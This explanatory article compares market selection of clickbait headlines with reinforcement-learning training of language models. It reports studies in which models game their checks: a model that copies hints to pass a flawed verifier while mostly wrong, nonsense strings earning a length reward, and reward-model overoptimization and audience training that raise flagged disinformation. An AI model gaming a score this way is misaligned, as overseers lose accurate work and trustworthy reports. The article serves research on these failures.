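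### Three styles of headline

Suppose that 70 percent of headlines are plain, 25 percent open a curiosity gap and 5 percent are misleading, and that these styles draw 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 clicks per hundred showings. Suppose also that each outlet writes in only one style and publishes next month in proportion to the clicks it received this month. Each style's new share is then its current share times its click-through rate, divided by the sum of those products for all three styles.

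| Round | Plain | Curiosity | Misleading | Average clicks per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 63% | 29% | 7% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 24% | 1.28 |
| 10 | 7% | 36% | 57% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 7% | 93% | 1.58 |

Curiosity headlines gain at first because they beat plain ones. They peak at 44 percent after six rounds and then lose ground to misleading headlines, even though no outlet has changed its style.

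Now let a developer train one model that starts with the same three probabilities. In reinforcement learning (RL), the usual name for this kind of training on a score, a widely used recipe subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each output, and average this over the outputs the new policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The developer then maximizes

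average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible policy under this objective is

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

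Let the reward be the logarithm of the click-through rate (CTR) and β be 1/10. Then exp(10 × log CTR) is the click-through rate to the tenth power, so the best policy is 7 percent plain, 36 percent curiosity and 57 percent misleading. Ten rounds of selection among outlets produce the same mix. Its average reward is 0.36 and it is 1.35 nats from the starting mix, so it scores 0.36 − 0.1 × 1.35, or about 0.23. A policy that wrote only misleading headlines would have a higher average reward, 0.47, but it would be 3 nats from the starting mix and score only 0.17.

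This match depends on the choice of reward. If the developer used the click-through rate instead of its logarithm, with the same penalty weight, the best policy would be 3 percent plain, 19 percent curiosity and 78 percent misleading. The match also applies to the best policy, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result holds when developers limit KL in other ways, such as by stopping early or relying on the step limit built into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm.

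A market also has no β, so selection among outlets continues into the eleventh round and beyond, whereas the penalized model stops changing once it reaches the optimum. Twenty rounds correspond to a β of 1/20, and endless selection corresponds to no penalty. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

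### Why a rare style spreads more slowly in training

The two processes can reach the same mix by different routes. For selection without separate rounds, evolutionary game theorists use the replicator equation:

rate of change of a share = share × (the style's CTR − the average CTR).

A style's relative growth rate is the growth in its share divided by the share itself. This rate depends on the style's lead over the average click-through rate, not on how common the style already is. The average starts at 1.105, so misleading headlines initially grow at a relative rate of 1.6 − 1.105 = 0.495 and curiosity headlines at 0.195.

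Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare this equation with the basic form of gradient training. In a softmax policy, each output has a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A gradient step changes each logit in proportion to

the style's probability × (the style's CTR − the average CTR).

The extra factor makes the updates for rare outputs small. The slope in the earlier one-parameter example contained p(1 − p) for the same reason.

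| Style | Starting share | Relative growth under selection | Relative growth under softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | −0.105 | −0.035 |
| Curiosity | 25% | 0.195 | 0.087 |
| Misleading | 5% | 0.495 | 0.063 |

The gradient therefore raises curiosity headlines faster than misleading ones at first, although misleading ones draw more clicks. After ten units of time, 78 percent of headlines are misleading under selection by the replicator equation. Under the gradient, with the same time scale, about 8 percent are misleading and 53 percent are curiosity headlines. Curiosity headlines later peak at about 72 percent, and misleading ones overtake them only at around time 45, compared with time 5 under selection. A developer who stopped training before then would have a model that mostly writes curiosity headlines, and might wrongly conclude that misleading headlines don't draw more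 clicks.

The same factor slows a policy's response when the rewards change. In an example from Hennes and colleagues, a player tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, a softmax policy hardly ever plays tails, so it is slow to learn how good tails has become. When Hennes and colleagues added a third, useless move, the policy's shortfall compared with the best fixed move grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator equation in separate rounds. A model that had nearly stopped writing plain headlines could be similarly slow to return to them after a platform began to penalize clickbait.

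Hennes and colleagues remove the extra factor by skipping the softmax when they compute the gradient. A natural gradient also removes it in the three-style example. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the logits change, so the resulting policy follows the replicator equation exactly. The gap between 0.063 and 0.495 thus comes from one way of computing updates, not from a general difference between markets and models.

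### One set of parameters for every topic

The equations so far treat each style as independent. This is roughly true of writers, since a crime reporter who starts writing teasing headlines doesn't affect the obituary headlines. But a single model writes both, so a change that makes its crime headlines tease more can do the same to its obituary headlines.

Imagine a model that has one parameter for both subjects, each of which makes up half of its articles. A teasing headline gains 1 click per hundred showings on crime stories and loses half a click on obituaries. If p is the probability of a tease, the slope of the expected score is

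p(1 − p) × (½ × 1 − ½ × 0.5) = 0.25 × p(1 − p).

This is always positive, so training makes the obituaries teasing even though that reduces clicks. Selection among separate obituary writers would have kept the obituaries plain. A real model has billions of parameters and can learn to treat the subjects differently, but only if its training includes enough obituaries.

Shared parameters can also favour a trick that earns no more than honest work. Under the replicator equation, two styles with equal click rates stay in the same ratio. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this need not hold for a trained model. In their setting, an automatic verifier gives a reward of 1 to every correct response and to some wrong ones, which they call hacks, and 0 to all other responses. A hack therefore never earns more than a correct response.

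Let h, g and n be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise the log-probability of hacks, correct responses and rejected responses most quickly. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted responses. Moya and colleagues prove that this share grows whenever

(h − g) · (g − n) + q × |h − g|² > 0.

The first product is positive if moving from rejected toward correct responses also moves the model toward hacks. The term with q is never negative and increases with the share of hacks, so a model that already hacks frequently tends to hack even more. In one of their simulations, correctness improved throughout when hacks initially made up 10 percent of accepted responses. Correctness rose and then fell when the initial share was 30 percent, and fell throughout when it was half.

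Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing the digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so the model could pass the check on every prompt by copying the hint. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers. They then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. After 20 rounds, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

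In a market, honest and misleading outlets that drew equal clicks would have coexisted unless chance favored one. The experiment makes hacking easy, since the researchers taught the model the trick and put the material for it in every prompt. It still shows that a trick can take over without scoring higher.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect hacks from the training record alone, even if it is complete, because the verifier's output would be the same if all the accepted responses were correct. Their remedy is to check whether some of the accepted responses are actually correct and adjust training accordingly. Checking a quarter of them raised correctness on the test prompts to 95.2 percent. Facebook's surveys served a similar purpose by asking users what they wanted from headlines, which clicks alone did not reveal.

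### A frozen score and changing readers

Readers who feel cheated by a headline can click less the next time. Upworthy's click rates fell over the period of its tests, possibly because readers tired of the style. A fixed verifier or reward model gives a teasing headline the same score even after a thousand similar ones. Selection by readers may therefore limit clickbait in a way that training on a fixed score does not, but only if readers notice the problem and change their behaviour.

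Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard early measurements of how far developers can optimize a model against a frozen score before the true goal suffers. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, they replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the comparisons. The smaller models' scores were the proxy reward.

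They then optimized GPT-3-type language models for the proxy reward, either through RL with PPO or through best-of-n, and looked up the gold reward of the results. At first both rewards rose. With more optimization the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off and then fell, which is the pattern called overoptimization. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The curves that best fitted the gold reward were

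best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty weight. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), while the RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different Goodhart effects. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

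Proxy models that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed more optimization before the gold reward fell. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tested only these two policy sizes, and both are small by today's standards. The gold reward was also another model's score, so the experiment leaves out any errors in the preferences people report to a labelling company.

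Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements of the policy's latest outputs would bring training closer to a market with live readers. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their RL curve. If a developer covers the same distance d in k equal stages and retrains the reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by

β × d × log k.

Four stages would therefore add 1.39 × β × d. This calculation was not tested, and it assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Even then, fresh judgements would come from labellers reading a few responses, while a newspaper's readers have seen its headlines for years.

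### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n comes closest to what an editor does with a pile of drafts. Its KL divergence depends only on n, provided no two drafts tie. Let u be the fraction of all possible drafts that score below a given one. Choosing the best of n makes that draft n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to appear, because the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

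KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For the 25 drafts that Upworthy's writers produced per story, this is 3.22 − 0.96 = 2.26 nats. Choosing from four headlines gives 0.64 nats, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10. At Upworthy, an editor shortlisted a few drafts before the test, so the figure would have fallen between those for four and 25 headlines if editor and readers had judged drafts roughly alike.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, RL used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. They explain that best-of-n only searches among outputs the starting model already produces, whereas each RL step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Some of the changes may not affect the score. This waste comes from the training process, since best-of-n cannot beat the ideal KL-penalized policy, which by definition has the highest average reward possible for its KL.

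KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the curves for RL and best-of-n were much more alike. At first, RL needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher. At least in this setting, the damage to gold reward depended more on how far the proxy reward had risen than on whether selection or gradient training had raised it.

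An RL step still differs from a best-of-n choice because it changes the model that writes the next drafts. A best-of-n choice leaves the model unchanged, so tomorrow's 25 drafts will be as good or bad as today's. RL thus provides a form of inheritance, which an editor's daily choice lacks unless writers learn from it or copy the winners.

More recent experiments combine selection with training by sampling many answers from a model already trained with RL. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, which amounts to best-of-k with a perfect judge. They credit Yue and colleagues (2025) with first reporting that a model without RL can beat its RL-trained version when k is large. Hayes and colleagues found the same on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5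 to 7 billion parameters. RL improved the first answer, but the original models solved more of the problems given enough attempts.

Suppose, for example, that the original model solves each of 100 problems 30 percent of the time. After RL, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The trained model therefore solves 60 problems no matter how many attempts it gets. The original solves about 30 with one attempt per problem, about 66 with three, and about 94 with eight.

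These experiments provide little evidence about overoptimization, because a mathematics answer can be checked against the correct one. An editor who picks among headlines by predicted clicks has no such check, so choosing from more drafts also increases selection for the predictor's errors.

### New headlines and lost variety

Selection cannot bring back a style that has disappeared, because a share of zero stays at zero in the replicator equation. Similarly, the optimal KL-penalized policy gives zero probability to anything the starting model could never write. Both processes depend on a supply of new variants.

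In the news market, much of the supply of new headlines comes from outside, through recruits and new sites. A model under training has to find new headlines among its own outputs. Training changes how likely each headline is, so the model can come to produce phrasings that were once very rare, but it can also concentrate on the best it has found so far. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), researchers used RL to train a model that proposed ways to improve other models' training. An automatic system carried out each proposal and returned the result as the reward. The average reward increased over training, but the highest did not.

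Hayes and colleagues measured the loss of variety more directly by comparing a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's answers to three sets of problems before and after RL. After RL, the model solved 52 problems it had previously got wrong, but failed 106 it had previously solved. In more than a quarter of those 106 cases, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so sampling more answers would not help much.

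Markets also lose variety, as the three-style example shows, and small populations can lose it by chance. If only one writer in a thousand uses a style, it disappears when she retires. A model can keep giving that style a probability of one in a thousand indefinitely, but training can also reduce the probability to almost nothing in a few updates meant to improve something else. Whether the market or the model loses more variety therefore depends on the number of writers, how freely new ones can enter, and how strongly the developer penalizes changes to the model.

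### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) trains a model by testing a population of altered copies. If selection among many individuals were safer than gradient training, ES should be less prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) claim in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that ES is less prone to reward hacking.

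Each round starts from one model with parameters θ. The algorithm makes 30 copies and adds a different set of random noise, ε, to all the parameters of each copy. Every copy answers the training prompts and receives a score. The algorithm then converts the scores to Z values, which measure how many standard deviations a copy is above or below the average of the 30, and updates the original model:

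new θ = old θ + α × average of (Z × ε),

where α is a step size. Copies that scored above average pull the model toward their own noise, and those below average push it away.

Suppose one copy has a parameter raised slightly and scores 3, while another has it lowered by the same amount and scores 1. Their Z values are +1 and −1. Both copies count in favour of raising the parameter, because the low scorer's noise is counted with its sign reversed. In a market, an outlet that fails disappears without pushing the others away from its style. The 30 copies also leave no descendants, because the next round begins from a single updated model. Hayes and colleagues describe ES as approximating a gradient through random perturbations. ES uses a population to estimate a direction, so it is not selection in Alchian's sense.

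ES and GRPO also differ in what they vary. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) sets out both update rules. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt from one model and limits how much one update can change their probabilities, while ES compares whole models. ES is a little like comparing newspapers by their total traffic instead of comparing headlines for one story.

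#### The conciseness experiment

The claim of less reward hacking rests on an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. They wrote the shortest correct answer to each prompt and subtracted a point for every character of difference in length between that answer and the model's response. The score didn't depend on whether the response was correct, so for "3 + 5 =", whose shortest correct answer is "8", any single character would earn full marks.

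With no KL penalty, or a very weak one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. Raising the penalty prevented this. ES produced no such strings, even without a KL penalty, and reached a similar average reward. It also changed the model's behaviour less. One ES setting had an average reward of 0.89 at a KL of 0.27, whereas a GRPO setting without hacking had 0.91 at a KL of 1.59.

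Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they present as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. RL tries random choices at every word or symbol, so it has many chances to find one that earns a high score. ES judges a model by the average score of slightly altered copies, so a trick that works only with precisely tuned parameters adds little to that average. A similar filter could operate among writers who copy imperfectly, since a style that works only when executed perfectly would not spread far.

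The experiment was small, with two training prompts, eight test prompts and four runs for each setting. The nonsense symbols are also only one kind of trick. A habit such as leaving out the footballer's name is easy to repeat, and small changes to the parameters would probably not disturb it. If so, averaging over nearby models would not steer ES away from it.

#### Later tests

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GRPO, using Qiu and colleagues' ES program. The original study had also used two of their models, on Countdown, where the task is to write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number.

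| Model and study | ES accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

ES did about equally well with the Llama model in both studies, while GRPO did far better in the repeat. The advantage Qiu and colleagues reported for ES may therefore be due in large part to how they ran GRPO. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible explanations. Across four tasks and two models, GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few points.

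They also found that ES damaged other abilities. As training on Countdown continued, the Qwen model's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 10 percent from its best level, but it stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 rounds, ES had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO. Much of this movement may have been noise, since Qiu and colleagues had noticed that the sizes of their parameter changes on Countdown hardly differed from those of a random walk.

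Hayes and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original ES study, report the opposite in mathematics. On the three problem sets where RL lost 106 answers and gained 52, ES lost 24 and gained 84. ES also solved more problems than RL when both models had several attempts. Both findings could be right, because Abdi and colleagues tested an ability unrelated to the training, while Hayes and colleagues tested other problems of the same kind. A model could keep a wide range of mathematical answers and still get worse at everyday reasoning.

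Neither of these later studies tested reward hacking, so the conciseness result still lacks an independent check. The digit task that Moya and colleagues used would suit such a check because its score has a known flaw and every prompt has a known correct answer. Researchers could train one copy of a model with ES and another with GRPO until the verifier accepted the same share of responses from each, and then count how many of the accepted responses were wrong.

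## Language models trained on clicks and audience choices

Meta, which owns Facebook, has used clicks from real audiences to train AdLlama, a language model that rewrites the text of advertisements. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), who all work or have worked for Meta, describe the training and a trial with almost 35,000 advertisers.

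### From old ad tests to a score

Before AdLlama, advertisers on Facebook could submit several versions of an ad's text, which they wrote themselves, and Meta's system found which drew the most clicks. Jiang and colleagues collected the results for English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. They paired versions that shared the same image, title and target audience and differed only in the main text. In each of the roughly 7 million pairs, they treated the version with the higher click-through rate as preferred.

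They then trained a reward model to give each text a score, r, such that the probability of text A beating text B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises the higher scorer's chance to 73 percent. On pairs not used in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time.

This result is about as weak as those of the models that predicted headline tests, which were right for 54 to 61 percent of pairs. Part of the shortfall comes from chance variation in the recorded clicks. A text shown 2,000 times with a click rate of 3 percent gets about 60 clicks, and that count varies by about 13 percent between random audiences. If true click rates vary by 14 percent, as assumed earlier for Upworthy, even a perfect judge would agree with only about 76 percent of the recorded winners at 2,000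 showings. A weak judge can also be useful when there are many drafts. Under the same assumption, an editor who recognized the better of two texts 57 percent of the time would gain about 6 percent in clicks by choosing her favourite of 25 drafts.

Jiang and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict each text's click rate directly, but this version was worse at ranking similar texts. A restaurant ad and a property ad draw different numbers of clicks whatever their wording, and comparing versions of the same ad removes that difference. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes another solution for headlines, which adds a separate term to the prediction for each article's appeal so that this appeal is not attributed to the headline.

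The policy started as a version of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters that Meta had already taught to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. Jiang and colleagues trained it further with PPO to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y),

where x is the advertiser's text, y is the model's rewrite, and β and α set the weights of the two penalties. They added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. Headlines grew longer over two decades without anyone in a position to stop it across the industry, whereas Meta could counter the same tendency by adding a term to the score.

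The penalties did not prevent overoptimization. PPO kept raising the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose among saved versions of the model.

### The trial on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the model trained only to imitate curated ads. After adjustment for earlier click rates and other characteristics, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 percent higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), a rise from about 3.1 to 3.3 clicks per hundred showings. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 13 percent, so an improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. The trial did not compare advertisers who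 had AdLlama with those who wrote everything themselves.

People select texts both before and after the gradient training. Advertisers wrote the versions in the training pairs, and Facebook users' clicks determined the winners. After AdLlama suggests new versions, the advertiser can select, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of an ad. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best. The reward model does not account for the advertiser's choice, but Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later one could weight the click rate by how likely advertisers are to select the text.

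Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8) but did not create more ads. The extra variations could raise clicks even if AdLlama's texts were no better. In the months before the trial, advertisers created about three variations per ad. If the true click rates of an ad's variations differ by 14 percent and the delivery system always finds the best one, 18.5 percent more variations would raise clicks by about 1.4 percent. The 6.7 percent therefore measures the combined effect of the model, the advertisers' choices and the delivery system.

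Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in a single round on historical data, so none of its own ads contributed to the score. If Facebook users had tired of its style during the trial, the model would not have changed it. The researchers propose feeding results from model-written ads back into training, which would also let the model adapt to new trends.

Clicks were a substitute for purchases. Jiang and colleagues explain that advertisers usually care about purchases per showing, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They do not report whether AdLlama increased purchases or described the products accurately. They mention that ads from the larger language model Meta used to train the imitation model tended to contain more invented details than ads written by people. Advertisers can reject false claims about their own products, but they may also profit from exaggerated ones. The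 rise in clicks could have come from clearer descriptions, exaggeration or both.

### Product titles tested against human ones

AdLlama learned from texts that people had written, but Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Chinese company Alibaba, used feedback on product titles written by a model. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, a language model wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products by imitating the style of good examples. A large shopping platform then tested these titles for two weeks against the titles people had written. Whenever a model-written title had a higher click rate than the human-written one, the two became a training pair.

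Chen and colleagues used 500,000 such pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winning text more probable relative to the losing one without a separate reward model. They gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in clicks. They also ran a parallel copy of the test and halved the weight of any pair whose winner did not also win there, which reduces the influence of texts that won by chance.

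| Training | Products where the new title beat the human one | Change in CTR compared with human titles |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the best title from each test | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Standard DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Without training on clicks, the model wrote titles that did worse than titles written by people. Training it to imitate winning titles helped a little, and training it on the contrast between winning and losing titles helped more.

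After the platform adopted the trained model in late 2024, click rates rose by 1.11 percent and revenue per thousand showings by 1.02 percent compared with human titles. So the extra clicks each brought in about as much revenue as earlier ones. If advertisers pay by the click, this would happen even if the extra visitors bought nothing.

### Teaching headline models what wins and why

Researchers trained headline models on audience response before today's language models existed. In *Clickbait?* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues set out to generate sensational headlines. They built a scorer that distinguished online headlines with many comments from headlines written by a summarization program, then used its score as the reward for reinforcement learning. Maximizing the score produced unnatural phrases, so they balanced it with ordinary training on example headlines. Human judges considered 60.8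 percent of the resulting headlines sensational.

More recent researchers have sought to increase clicks without producing clickbait. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, reports that DPO on Upworthy's test results made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. *From What Works to Why It Works*, which describes the same approach, reports that standard fine-tuning on test results raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 percent and narrowed the model's vocabulary.

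The word gained 43 percentage points during one model's training. In the earlier example, replacing a tenth of an industry's writers each year moved clickbait by about one point a year. The two figures measure different things, but they show how much faster one model can change than a profession. Because the model uses the same parameters for every headline, a word that did well in some tests can spread to subjects where it never helped.

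Sudhir's remedy is to teach the model why some headlines do better than others. A language model proposes reasons why one headline beat another, and the researchers check them against test results. During fine-tuning, they give the headline model the surviving reasons as text. *From What Works to Why It Works* contrasts this with DPO's penalty, which limits how much the model changes but not in which direction. Sudhir reports that the method produced higher engagement and a richer vocabulary than plain DPO, and that human raters preferred its headlines.

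The checking step is essential because the recorded winner is often just lucky, and a language model that has to explain the result will produce a reason even then. In Sudhir's example, one headline drew 19 clicks from 3,017 showings and another drew 26 from 2,974, a lead of 38 percent. Two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much in more than a quarter of such tests.

Even well-tested reasons may not prevent clickbait as defined here. The examples in *From What Works to Why It Works* include curiosity gaps, and a model can leave out the main fact without using words like "shocking". *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) prompts a headline model to be faithful to the article and invent nothing, but one of the four strategies in the prompt is to withhold a key detail without being misleading. A headline that followed this instruction could be true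 and still be clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as an excess of otherwise legitimate cues. It uses one guide model to push the wording toward engagement and another to limit exaggeration.

Some tests in the Upworthy archive also had faulty randomization. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) excludes the flagged tests, whereas Sudhir gives the count for the full archive and mentions no exclusion. A model trained on the faulty tests could wrongly attribute the effect of time of day on clicks to the headline. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) warns of the same problem when developers train on non-experimental data, because a trend over time can affect both what people write and how readers respond.

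Some systems instead test headlines on live readers. *LOLA* (2024) combines a language model with live headline tests. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026), a language model proposes several headlines, and the system uses readers' clicks to decide which ones to keep showing. After 10 clicks in 500 views, for example, the system estimates a headline's click rate at 11/502, or about 2.2 percent, and treats that estimate as less certain than one based on more views. It drops weak headlines early. Later, a model trained on clicks chooses among the candidates for each reader. The publisher's original headline stays in the test as a control, which Upworthy's tests lacked.

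### Simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it more deceptive or harmful. The title refers to an essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. Testing on real readers takes time, so El and Zou replaced them with a language model playing different characters.

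The researchers had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay true to the source. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each gave their thoughts and chose one of the messages. These people had short biographies, and many were apparently film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

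El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model produced before writing it, and discards the other message. The model is like a writer who copies her successful headlines without knowing why they worked. Text feedback adds training to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages, so the model also learns something about the audience.

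Training compared each message only with another draft from the same model, then taught the model to imitate the better one. El and Zou describe this as competition, but no firm entered or left a market, and no rival adapted.

#### Gains and harms

El and Zou measured gains by having the simulated audience choose between messages from each trained model and its untrained version. The table shows how many percentage points above 50 percent the trained model's win rate was.

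| Model and method | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 2.41 | 5.44 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 3.04 | 7.51 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 4.16 | 2.82 |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 4.87 | 2.43 |

To measure harms, they had GPT-4o check the messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. The next table gives the percentage it flagged. "Imitation" means rejection fine-tuning.

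| Harm | Qwen untrained | Qwen imitation | Qwen text feedback | Llama untrained | Llama imitation | Llama text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
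| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts under text feedback. The share of posts flagged rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. The reported 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing means that about three more of Llama's sales pitches per thousand were flagged. Three runs of the same check on the untrained Llama gave 1.76, 2.54 and 2.54 percent, so this rise is smaller than the variation between runs.

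Some of the checks are also narrower than their names suggest. A message counted as disinformation if it contained a number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. One trained model, for instance, wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. This check would miss an invented quote and flag a correct number from another source. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which can appear in a truthful statement. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 examples for each check except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

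Llama's social media posts are an exception to the general pattern. Their disinformation fell by 14.7 percent with rejection fine-tuning and by 28.9 percent with text feedback, while the posts won more often. El and Zou do not explain the fall. Before training, Llama invented numbers far more often than Qwen did, and the audience may have preferred the drafts without invented numbers. Training on an audience's choices pushes a model toward whatever distinguishes the winning drafts from the losing ones, which need not be harmful.

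The flagged harms can explain only a small part of the gains. In sales, Llama's text feedback model won 55.93% of its contests, 5.93 points above an even split, while the share of its pitches flagged for misrepresentation rose by 0.32 points. Even if all of those extra misleading pitches had won, instead of half, they would have added only 0.16 points to its win rate.

El and Zou also tested this model on real people. They asked 38 participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and the participants chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2 percent), close to the result with simulated buyers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 products, so it somewhat overstates the certainty. The choices also do not show whether participants would have noticed a false claim or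 been satisfied with the product.

#### Does modelling the audience add harm?

In these results, imitating the winners was enough to produce most of the harm, and learning the audience's reasons added little. Across the ten combinations of model and harm in the table, the flagged share rose by an average of 0.95 percentage points with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the winners, and 1.02 points with text feedback, which also trains it on the audience's reasons. El and Zou conclude that the two methods had similar effects on average, with differences between models and tasks, although they write elsewhere that text feedback brought steeper increases in harm.

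A second experiment makes this conclusion less certain. El and Zou replaced the biographies with randomly chosen demographic details such as age, education and income. Both methods again made the models more persuasive, but the harms were weaker and less consistent. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, while the average change in election disinformation was about zero. The average relative change across the ten combinations was −1 percent for rejection fine-tuning and +17 percent for text feedback. Most of that 17 percent comes from two cases that started from low levels, Qwen's social media disinformation and Llama's sales misrepresentation.

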